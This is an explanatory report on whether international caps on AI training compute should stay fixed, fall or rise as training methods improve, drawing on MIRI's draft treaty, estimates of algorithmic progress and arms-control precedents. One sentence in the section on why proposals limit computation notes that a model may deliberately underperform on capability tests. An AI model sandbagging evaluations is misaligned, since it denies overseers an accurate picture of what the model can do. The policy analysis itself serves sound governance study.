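# Fixed, rising or declining limits on AI training, and how arms treaties allowed for modernization

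## What a training cap limits and how it can change over time

A training cap limits how much computation, measured in arithmetic operations, anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several draft international agreements include one out of concern that more capable models could cause a catastrophe. Under these drafts, governments would stop developers from building such models until researchers know how to do so safely. Training methods improve, however, so a developer who stays under the same cap can build a better model each year. Negotiators therefore have to decide whether the cap should stay fixed, fall or rise. American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem when they wrote limits on missiles that engineers kept improving.

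### Training runs and FLOP

The AI models at issue consist of a very large set of numbers called parameters. In a training run, computers expose the model to data and adjust its parameters step by step to improve its performance. Most of this work happens in pre-training, a long run on a large and varied dataset. Post-training is any further training of the same model after that, for example on a narrower set of examples. When people use the finished model, the computation that produces its answers is called inference.

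The size of a training run is measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers state in FLOP per second. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and the chip's rate to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100 processor, working at 312 trillion operations per second for a week, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore take about 5,300 such processors a week at full speed, though processors in real runs do not reach full speed.

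There is no agreed standard for which computation counts toward a training total. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. Heim and Koessler recommend counting pre-training alone because fine-tuning (post-training on a smaller dataset) usually takes about 1% as much computation. A prohibition needs a wider definition, since developers would have a reason to move work into whatever the treaty left out. The most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), treats any process that optimizes a model's parameters as a training run. It also sets a separate, lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP on post-training, chiefly to prevent large modifications of existing models. It counts operations both in the number format actually used and as their equivalent in a standard 16-bit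 format, then takes the higher figure, so that a developer cannot shrink the total by switching formats.

### Why proposals limit computation instead of capability

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, would prefer to limit what models can do. But nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that testing after training may be too late, because people may be unable to contain a dangerous model once it exists.

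A developer can estimate the FLOP of a training run in advance from the model's design and the amount of data, and developers already do this because large runs cost millions of dollars. Outsiders can check the figure too. Heim and Koessler point out that a company renting out processors can see how much computation a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or model design. Capabilities are harder to predict and to check. An inspector testing for them would need access to the model and considerable expertise, and could hardly ever prove that a capability is absent. A developer can choose flattering tests, and a model may even underperform deliberately.

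So far, though, the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A treaty would have to provide a way to verify them. The MIRI draft does this by requiring that any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors be in a declared and monitored facility. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Small clusters outside the monitored facilities could therefore break the draft's prohibition only very slowly.

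FLOP can be measured, but it is only a proxy for what the parties care about. According to Heim and Koessler, training computation correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect. MIRI points out a weakness that matters more for a treaty meant to last for years. Scaling laws, the statistical relationships between computation and performance, hold algorithms and data quality constant, but in practice both improve rapidly.

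### Caps and reporting thresholds

In laws and proposals, a training cap is the number of FLOP above which training is unlawful, while a reporting threshold is the number above which training is lawful but brings duties such as notice, approval or monitoring. The draft by Scher and colleagues contains both. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than was used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a government must report the run beforehand, and inspectors must approve it in writing. Runs below 10²² FLOP are free of oversight. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an earlier draft whose main measure is a prohibition.

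The training compute figures in existing law are reporting thresholds. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train counts as posing systemic risk unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The amendments of July 2026 kept these duties, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required developers to notify the US government of training above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. For international agreements, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

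A good reason for moving a reporting threshold can be a bad reason for moving a cap. Developers of leading models have been doubling their training computation roughly every six months, so a fixed reporting threshold covers more models each year, and cheaper hardware brings startups and universities into its scope. Heim and Koessler count the resulting burden on developers and regulators as a reason to raise the threshold. A cap doesn't create a growing number of large runs to process, because it prohibits them. Raising it to help a university would allow every well-funded company the same larger run. A treaty can instead help the university by exempting harmless work, as the MIRI draft does for medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

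A reporting threshold could also be tied to the largest model in existence, for instance by setting it ten times lower, so that regulators would always be looking at the leading models. This would not work for a cap, which would never move because no lawful run could overtake the largest model.

Arguments for lowering a threshold over time apply better to a cap, but not completely. If a given capability takes less computation each year, lowering either a threshold or a cap keeps it covering that capability. Heim and Koessler think a threshold need fall no faster than efficiency improves, and possibly more slowly, because defences may improve and society may learn to live with models of a given ability. That reasoning applies to a cap only to the extent that society can adapt to the feared harm. It has little force against the permanent loss of human control, the harm that worries MIRI.

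These differences reflect the consequences of setting a limit too low. A reporting threshold that is too low creates unnecessary paperwork and testing for developers, while a cap that is too low prevents them from training useful models. Heim and Koessler conclude that a measure as crude as FLOP should serve as a first filter and should generally not determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs. A training cap uses FLOP to make that kind of final decision. MIRI defends this on the grounds that better measures are available only once a model is finished, so the dispute depends on whether people would have time to respond after the first dangerous model was trained.

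### Effective compute

AI can continue to improve under a limit on computation. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that this is true even if the limit is below the amounts developers commonly use today, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models. Fixed, falling and rising caps are easier to compare using a single quantity that combines the computation limit with the effect of these methods.

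Researchers call this quantity effective compute. It expresses the performance of a model as the amount of computation that would have been necessary to reach the same performance with the methods of a base year. For a treaty it can be written as

E(t) = C(t) × A(t)

where C(t) is the number of FLOP that the cap permits in year t, and A(t) is the efficiency of the methods available in that year, with A = 1 in the first year. If A has reached 3, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the start.

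Under this formula, permitted effective compute, E, stays at its first-year value only if C(t) equals C(0) divided by A(t), so the permitted FLOP must fall by the same factor by which efficiency rises. If the cap falls more slowly than that, E still grows. For example, if efficiency triples each year and the parties halve the cap each year, E grows by 50% annually.

Suppose, as an illustration, that A triples every year. MIRI cites an estimate of about that size but believes that the recent pace is much faster. The table gives permitted effective compute as a multiple of its first-year value.

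| Years after the start | Efficiency (A) | Cap cut threefold each year | Fixed cap | Cap doubled each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 27 | 1 | 27 | 216 |

With a starting cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the falling cap drops to about 3.7 × 10²² after three years, not far above the level at which the MIRI draft begins to require reports, while permitted effective compute stays the same. The fixed cap remains at 10²⁴, but a developer who obeys it can now train a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first year. The rising cap, which doubles each year, reaches 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and permits the equivalent of 2.16 × 10²⁶. The parties agreed to a factor of eight in that 216-fold increase, and better methods supplied the other factor of 27. A government that considered only the doubling when it agreed to the schedule would have underestimated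 the increase by that factor of 27.

Arms control faces a similar problem, because weapons can improve while a treaty limits their number. A launcher counts as one launcher whether its missile is old and inaccurate or new and precise. Quantitative limits set how many weapons a party may have, whereas qualitative limits govern what the weapons can do or how they are built. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement, SALT I, froze the number of strategic ballistic missile launchers in 1972. Its successor, SALT II, also restricted new designs and allowed each side one new type of missile, while the START treaty of 1991 permitted modernization within numerical ceilings. A training cap does not fit neatly into either category, because it restricts the size of each run, and the training article of the MIRI draft does not limit how many runs a country may carry out. It resembles the Threshold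 Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent and which capped each underground nuclear test at 150 kilotons. Unlike kilotons, which measure the explosion itself, FLOP measures an input to training, and the capability of the resulting model also depends on A.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats efficiency as a single number, but a new method may help a great deal with mathematics and hardly at all with biology, so the value of A depends on which performance one measures. Heim and Koessler report no agreement on that choice, or on when in a model's life to take the measurement. The timing matters because post-training and related techniques can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would, at little extra cost. Effective compute is useful for comparing the three directions, but it would work poorly as a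 treaty limit. It also shares the main defect of capability as a legal limit, which is that nobody can determine it reliably until the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore advise regulators against using it for now.

The parties' actions also affect how much A rises. The MIRI draft would restrict research into better algorithms and limit monitored runs to a list of approved techniques. The better these restrictions worked, the closer A would stay to 1 and the more effective a fixed cap would remain.

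Finally, the formula omits the computation spent when a model is in use. A single answer takes very little compared with training. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, took as much computation as a trillion single inferences. But a developer can improve performance by letting a model reason at greater length or attempt a problem many times. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ in a system that makes up the difference with computation during use. These figures are illustrative, but the lower one equals the MIRI cap. Two developers with identical training runs and methods have the same E, even if one can run a thousand times as much inference as the other.

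## How fast algorithmic progress weakens a fixed number

OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b, a small model released in 2025, with about as much computation as it had used for GPT-3 in 2020. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. A fixed cap just above GPT-3's training total would have allowed both. Anson Ho compares the two models in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review for the research institute Epoch AI, and derives an improvement in methods of two to five times a year. Other estimates run from 1.6 to 60 times a year. Under a fixed cap, developers could therefore achieve what once required 100 times as much computation after about ten years at the lowest estimate, or about one year at the highest.

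### Estimates from text prediction

Most later work starts from the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. In each evaluation a model had to predict the next word in a standard collection of text, and researchers call its prediction error the loss. Loss falls as models grow and see more data, roughly according to the equation

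L = L₀ + a/N^p + b/D^q

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and L₀ is the error that remains however large the model becomes. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results.

Ho and his co-authors measure progress by counting a model's parameters (N) and training data (D) for more with each passing year, so a 2020 model counts as having more of both than a 2015 model of the same size. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the growth rates of the two adjustments add up to the growth of effective compute. The best fit implied that the computation needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain each year, which most authors round to 3, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. With updated data, Ho now gives a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64 for the annual gain.

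Developers adopted better methods and larger computers at the same time, so the statistics cannot cleanly separate their effects. The equation also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Ho now calls this assumption "clearly false" and accepts a criticism by the researcher Parker Whitfill that it could make the estimated rate of progress much too high or too low. The study also covers only pre-training, so it leaves out the gains from post-training, which have become very important since 2023.

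### Estimates from benchmark scores

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, are closer than loss to what matters for a treaty. But models soon score close to 100% on any one of them, so no single benchmark covers many years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, reaching 50% when the two are equal. They then found the capability and difficulty values that best fit 1,324 actual scores.

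The 2025 paper converts capability into efficiency by modeling capability as k × log(F) + m, where F is training FLOP, k is the capability gained from additional computation, and m is the quality of the methods. The rate of algorithmic progress is the rise in m over time divided by k. The central estimate is a 6-fold efficiency gain per year, with confidence intervals that range from 2-fold to 50-fold depending on which family of models is used to estimate k. The wide range is unsurprising, since k is estimated from only 12 models across three generations of Meta's Llama. A different statistical method applied to the same data gave a 20-fold gain per year.

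Aaron Scher of MIRI, the first author of its draft agreement, preferred a method without such an equation. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he picked a capability level, listed each model that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model, and drew a line through those models. He repeated this for a dozen levels of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, using models released between March 2023 and September 2025. On the median line, the training computation needed to reach a given level fell 16-fold a year. An average with weights he chose himself gave 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

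The median deserves more trust than the average, because the individual lines range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. The steepest line begins with Grok 3, which xAI used an enormous amount of computation to train. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less computation, but methods had not improved that much in a week. When a reader objected that Grok 3 and one Llama model were largely responsible for the result, Scher removed both. The average fell to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold.

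Scher and the critic disagreed more about method than about their forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher predicted that a year after its release a developer could match its score with a twentieth of the compute, and the critic predicted about a thirteenth. Overall, Scher estimates that the compute needed to match existing models falls by a factor of 20 each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

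In his February 2026 review, Ho estimated algorithmic progress, including post-training, at about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, but called the evidence "pretty shoddy". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4 times a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

A much lower figure comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 processors. The organizers publish the details of every record. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) compared these records with the original GPT-2 of 2019 and found a gain of about 1.6 times a year with the data held constant. A rough allowance for better data raised the gain to about 2.2 times a year.

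### Why the estimates differ

Scher separates two questions that people often treat as one. The first is how quickly the computation needed to reach a capability falls once somebody has reached it. The second is how far better methods would advance the best models if computation stayed the same. Catching up can be faster than advancing the frontier because developers know that the goal is achievable and can use the existing model to produce training data. They may also use distillation, in which a new model learns from the outputs of an existing one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of BERT, the model it learned from, with about 3% of the training computation.

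Most estimates of the computation used to train a distilled model leave out the computation used to train the original model, so part of the measured saving comes from how the computation is counted. Under a treaty, the saving could still be real. MIRI's draft would let people keep using models trained before it took effect, including models far above the cap. Unless the treaty also prohibited it, a developer could lawfully use one of these to train a smaller model. The faster, catch-up estimates therefore apply to capabilities that exist when the treaty is signed. Estimates of progress at the frontier are a better guide to capabilities that no model yet has, because distillation offers no comparable shortcut to them. A government worried about more people gaining access to what today's best models can do should plan for progress of something like 16 times a year, but that figure would probably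 overstate how fast developers under a cap could approach superintelligence.

Benchmarks also capture improvements that loss on ordinary text does not, especially those from post-training. Some of these improvements are less valuable than they look, because developers can tune a model to popular tests and test questions sometimes leak into the training data. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, score higher partly because they use more computation for each answer. Scher's estimate uses their scores at the highest setting but leaves out this computation. These effects make benchmark estimates too high as measures of training efficiency, whereas the 2024 study's estimate is probably too low because it omits post-training.

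The estimated rate of progress also depends on the capability level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) calculates how quickly the computation needed to train image classifiers fell. For models that classify 60% of images correctly, it halved every 7.7 months. At 88% accuracy, close to the best models of the time, it halved in less than three weeks. Estimates are least reliable for levels that developers have only just reached, because the record is short and the first model to get there may have used more computation than it needed, as Grok 3 did. Negotiators would have to rely on these estimates, because those levels would concern them most.

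Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are fairly similar. He attributes most of the gain to developers filtering their data more carefully and generating new data for the tasks they care about. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares changes in model design since GPT-2 with changes in publicly available training data and concludes that most of the progress came from data, though Patel and Han call it naive to infer that the work on models mattered much less. The source of the gain doesn't change how fast a treaty's cap weakens, but it affects what the parties could do about it, because controls on new algorithms alone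 would not limit improvements in data.

### The time until a cap loses a factor of 100

If methods become r times as efficient each year, then after ln(100) ÷ ln(r) years a given amount of computation can do what takes 100 times as much today. The table uses this formula to show how long it would take before a training run at the MIRI draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could reach the capabilities that take 10²⁶ FLOP today.

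| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what 10²⁶ does today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small models, fixed data | 1.6 | 9.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss, pre-training only | 3 | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Benchmarks | 6 | 2.6 |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Judgement, including post-training | 10 | 2.0 |
| Scher, median | Benchmarks, catching up | 16 | 1.7 |
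| Scher, weighted average | Benchmarks, catching up | 60 | 1.1 |

The uncertainty within a single estimate is as large as the differences between estimates. Ho's interval for algorithmic progress is 2 to 50 times a year, so a hundredfold gain in efficiency could take anywhere from 1.2 to 6.6 years.

A loss of this size has already happened once, at least on benchmark scores. In March 2023, GPT-4 became the first model in Scher's data to pass a score of 20 on the index. By July 2025, the training computation needed to reach that score had fallen about 150-fold by his fitted line, or 8.6-fold a year. If governments had capped training at a hundredth of GPT-4's computation on the day it was released, and progress had continued at that rate despite the cap, developers could have lawfully matched GPT-4 on this index in a little over two years.

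The cap also weakens while diplomats are negotiating. MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after publication. Over two years, methods would improve 9-fold at 3 times a year, the slowest of the language-model rates that Scher and MIRI discuss, and 256-fold at 16 times a year. If the negotiators wrote a number into the first draft and never revisited it, most or all of the hundredfold margin could be gone by the time the treaty took effect.

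Small clusters that nobody monitors become more useful too. If algorithms become 10 times more efficient each year, after two years a run of 10²² FLOP would achieve what 10²⁴ does now. One of the 16-processor clusters that the MIRI draft exempts from declaration could then achieve that result in about a week instead of two years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes the end point of this trend, when a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and limits on computation no longer work at all. Lowering the treaty's limit would not help with hardware that inspectors cannot find.

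### Whether progress would continue at this rate under a cap

The historical estimates come from a period in which developers kept increasing their computation, and a cap would end that growth. In the 2024 study, Ho and his co-authors attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in language models to greater scale, so even a fixed cap would remove the larger source of progress. It might also slow improvement in methods, if better methods depend on scale.

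Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this dependence. They took small language models, removed or replaced one component at a time, and measured how much more computation the altered model needed to reach the same loss. At a level of performance that takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations they tested together reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 7.9. This is less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the individual reductions, because some of the improvements overlap.

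They then trained models of two designs at increasing sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The newer design was the transformer, which underlies almost all current language models, and the older was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a better one. But most later refinements to the transformer saved the same proportion of computation at every size.

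Extending these trends to the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, implies a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. The transformer and a better balance between model size and amount of data, known as Chinchilla scaling, account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is bold because, as Ho notes, the experiments stopped at or below 10¹⁸ FLOP while the conclusions reach as far as 10²³. Gundlach and his co-authors also did not test better data or post-training.

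The study concludes that limits on computation, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. The effect is less certain for a cap as high as 10²⁴ FLOP, which is almost 80 times the budget to which the study extended its results. Developers under that cap would keep every gain the study counts and lose only the benefit of methods whose advantage appears above it. Governments would need a much lower cap to slow progress by denying researchers large amounts of computation.

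The study gives another reason to expect slower erosion, which is that rates of progress depend on the starting point. Transformers that use only part of the network for each word seem to become 63% more efficient every year as budgets grow when measured against the LSTM, but they have a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer. A treaty's starting point would be the methods in use when it took effect, which already include the transformer. Historical rates that start in 2012 therefore overstate the erosion to expect, unless somebody finds another change as large as the transformer.

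Researchers might well find a more efficient training method without breaking the cap. The speedrun contestants work on eight processors, half the size of the largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves undeclared. Their records add up to roughly a 30-fold gain over GPT-2, and Gundlach finds nearly the same gains in a model twelve times larger than the one they train. The competition's founder acknowledges that some of the tricks probably don't transfer to the scale of leading models. Ho cites an OpenAI researcher, Alex Paino, who has said that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. A cap would make this less of an obstacle, because nobody would need a method to work at a larger scale than they could legally test.

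Recent history also suggests that progress can continue without more training computation. Ho observes that models improved over the year before his review even though their training computation grew little, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Developers could keep improving their data under a cap.

AI systems could speed up algorithmic progress. Barnett warns that a model able to do AI research might improve methods rapidly just by running, and the regime he considers would let people keep using existing models that are not catastrophically dangerous. Ho thinks a shortage of training computation would probably hold such a process back, but he gives about a 15% chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. A training run at a fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then be equivalent to a run of 10²⁹ FLOP before the improvement.

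Progress beyond today's frontier would probably be slower under a cap than the recent benchmark estimates imply, because larger runs would no longer multiply the value of new methods and no stronger models would be available to learn from. The evidence does not show that progress would stop, however. Barnett concludes that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably also need some restrictions on research.

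### Sudden gains

Some of the largest algorithmic improvements arrived all at once rather than at a steady annual rate. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the transformer, introduced in 2017, reduced the computation needed for a given loss by a factor of 7.2 (confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). That equals almost two years of progress at the average rate they estimate. Other measurements are higher. Gundlach and his co-authors put the gain over the LSTM at about 77-fold for 2017 compute budgets, and in an earlier comparison on English-to-French translation, the reduction was 61-fold relative to a 2014 design.

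Suppose a treaty cut its cap threefold each year to match average algorithmic progress, and a 7.2-fold gain arrived on top of that. Permitted effective compute would jump 7.2-fold, and the scheduled cuts would take 1.8 years to offset the gain if there were no other progress. At the top of the confidence interval, they would take about 3.5 years. The threefold average already includes the transformer, so progress in ordinary years must have been slower. A smooth schedule based on that average would therefore be too strict in most years and too loose after a large jump.

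Governments might not notice such a gain in time. Gundlach and colleagues note that a method whose benefit grows with scale can look unremarkable in small experiments, so its value may become clear only after somebody has used it in a large run. A large gain can also come without a new design. Chinchilla scaling changed only how developers divided their computation between model size and data, and it reduced the computation needed by a factor of two to four at the scale of leading models. The first reasoning models, which appeared in 2024, brought a gain on science and mathematics benchmarks that Ho and a colleague put at roughly tenfold, though they used more computation for each answer. The statistical studies measure averages over several years, so they can't be used to predict when another gain of this kind will come.

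## Holding the cap fixed

Nobody can predict when the next large gain in efficiency will come, so a treaty that adjusts its cap to keep pace with better methods will sometimes adjust it wrongly. A fixed cap avoids this problem but becomes less effective as methods improve. Its more careful supporters therefore also want controls on the methods themselves, which would keep efficiency (A) near 1.

### The case for a number that does not move

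The physicist Anthony Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay first published in 2023, that limits on AI must be hard and as unambiguous as possible so that governments can verify and enforce them. A fixed number suits this purpose because inspectors apply the same test every year, and nobody can dispute which year's limit applies to a training run that spans two years.

But how easily inspectors can verify a cap depends more on its size than on whether it changes. At the chip speeds MIRI assumes, 100 H100 processors could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in just under four months, while a run of 10²⁷ would need 100,000 of them for the same time. Scher and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 chips easy to find and one with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A cap low enough to be safe may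 therefore be hard to police. MIRI acknowledges that higher caps are more practical to monitor, but it gave this little weight when choosing its own.

With a fixed number, companies also know what hardware is worth buying, and each government knows how large a training run its rivals may carry out. Other rules can be built around the number, as in the MIRI draft, where the limit of 16 H100s on undeclared clusters was chosen partly to suit the training limits. However, governments care more about how capable a rival's models may become than about how much computation it may use, and a fixed number makes capability predictable only if training methods don't change.

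Even then, the supply of chips may grow. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause agreed by two rival countries. As computing power grows during the pause, a secret project needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, so the other country has less time to respond. Cooperation ends when the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs either country more than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's numerical example, this happens after 18.9 months, and cheaper monitoring or verified safety research by both sides would postpone it. The exact month depends on the assumptions, but a fixed training cap does not by itself stop countries from accumulating chips. The MIRI draft therefore allows limits on annual chip production and restricts research into better AI chips.

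The third argument is that a fixed number spares the parties repeated bargaining. Each renegotiation would give a dissatisfied government a chance to demand concessions or leave, whereas a fixed cap stays in force if the parties disagree. But controls on methods bring back much of the bargaining, because officials must decide which techniques to approve, which research to restrict and which projects to exempt. Approving a technique that doubles training efficiency doubles the permitted effective compute, just as doubling the cap would.

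The Threshold Test Ban Treaty shows that a fixed number can last. The United States and the Soviet Union never changed its limit of 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues describe its purpose as hindering the development of larger warheads. Both countries kept designing and testing warheads under the limit until they stopped testing in the early 1990s. That work did not loosen the limit, because it applied to the size of the explosion. The limit was still difficult to verify, and the treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the parties had agreed on new ways to measure explosions.

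### Why MIRI chose 10²⁴ and 10²²

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence. Developers can predict a larger model's loss from smaller experiments, but MIRI points out that they can't reliably infer from loss whether a model will have abilities such as conducting AI research. MIRI therefore set the cap below the computation used to train existing models that did not seem dangerous in the relevant sense. DeepSeek-R1 had taken about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10²⁴. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed cap, and a run at the cap would have cost around a million dollars.

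The gap between the cap and the frontier is a safety margin, which allows for error about where the danger begins and for improvements in methods before the agreement takes effect. MIRI also suspected that the best models of 2025 were close to some dangerous abilities. Companies had started to say that they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. With a cap at the frontier, a small error could have permitted a dangerous model.

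MIRI wants to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous systems, and it hopes that these are much more capable than today's models. That aim does not strictly require a cap below the frontier, though someone worried about job losses might want to stop any new model from exceeding the existing ones. MIRI keeps the cap low because it does not know how far beyond today's models the unacceptable danger begins.

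Scher and his co-authors cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for a limit below existing levels. The comparison is loose, because the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships under that treaty, while the draft would let people keep using existing AI models that exceed its cap.

Models trained at the lower number, 10²², had so far appeared harmless, and hobbyists would be unlikely to reach it by accident. The band between the two numbers would also provide early warning, because inspectors would monitor training runs in that range and test the resulting models. If the models improved from year to year without more computation, inspectors would learn that methods were advancing despite the restrictions, and the treaty body could change the numbers.

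### Freezing the methods

To make such changes unnecessary, the draft restricts research that would significantly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computation needed to train it. It also restricts research on training across many scattered sites, which would help developers evade monitoring. Officials would ban some of this research and allow the rest under supervision. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

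The draft supports its research restrictions with a whitelist of approved techniques. Inspectors would check a developer's code against the list before any run in the monitored band. The list would cover model designs, training algorithms and ways of selecting or generating data, and MIRI expects it to consist of methods that existed before the agreement. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, explains how this would hinder a secret research group. The group might develop a better method on a small hidden cluster, but it would want a much larger one for the final training run. Most large clusters would be monitored, and inspectors there would recognize the method as new.

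If inspections work well, A stays at 1 in the monitored band. Below 10²² FLOP nobody checks the techniques, so A could rise there if people broke the research ban. MIRI acknowledges that its numbers rest on two gambles. The first is that 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence with the methods and data available when the agreement begins. Every year of negotiation makes this gamble riskier. The second is that illicit research will not improve methods so much that 10²² FLOP becomes enough.

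The hundredfold gap between the two numbers indicates how badly the research ban can fail before the design stops working. Suppose training with the frozen methods becomes dangerous just above 10²⁴ FLOP. An unmonitored run of 10²² FLOP would then become dangerous once illicit methods were about 100 times as efficient. Someone who also broke the training rules would need a smaller improvement, because an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days, and a tenfold gain would be enough at that scale.

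Data is a weak point in the whitelist. An inspector can compare a training algorithm with an approved one, but Scher says that improvements in training data could be difficult to detect, and that methods for proving which data a developer used need more research. He suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated data or the subjects that the data covers. If most recent progress has come from data, as Patel and Han argue, an inspector who checked only algorithms would miss most of the increase in A. The whitelist also leaves out techniques that do not change a model's parameters, such as better prompting, so only the research ban could limit progress in those.

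### Whether inspectors could verify a research ban

In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. In 2026 he examined 28 possible measures, from whistleblower rewards to automated code review, and remained uncertain how easy verification would be.

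The main difficulty is that useful research can require very little computation. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examines how much computation developers used to devise the techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the techniques required less than the capacity of eight H100s, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP in total. A 16-processor cluster could do that much computation in less than a day. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

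Other facts make inspection easier. The value of some important methods becomes clear only in large experiments, which are easier to notice. Few people can advance the frontier. Scher estimates thousands or tens of thousands, so a government might struggle to recruit many leading researchers for a secret project unnoticed. Inspectors could interview researchers, and the treaty body could pay informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010.

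Criminal penalties would also drive most researchers and investors out of the field. Scher informally guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. For example, if methods improve tenfold a year at full effort and the exponent shrinks in proportion to effort, then with a tenth of the effort they would improve by a factor of 10^0.1, or about 1.26, each year. A hundredfold gain would take 20 years instead of two. This probably overstates how much the ban would slow progress, because those who continued might include very able researchers backed by a government.

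State programmes are the hardest case. Barnett notes that a government unwilling to admit inspectors to its military data centres may also refuse them access to classified research. Rivals then couldn't be sure that it had no secret programme, even if none existed. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand short-notice inspections that the inspected country may not refuse, but no member has ever done so. Research restrictions would probably stop open work at companies and universities and greatly slow the rest. They offer much weaker assurance against a small state laboratory, which could keep raising A in secret.

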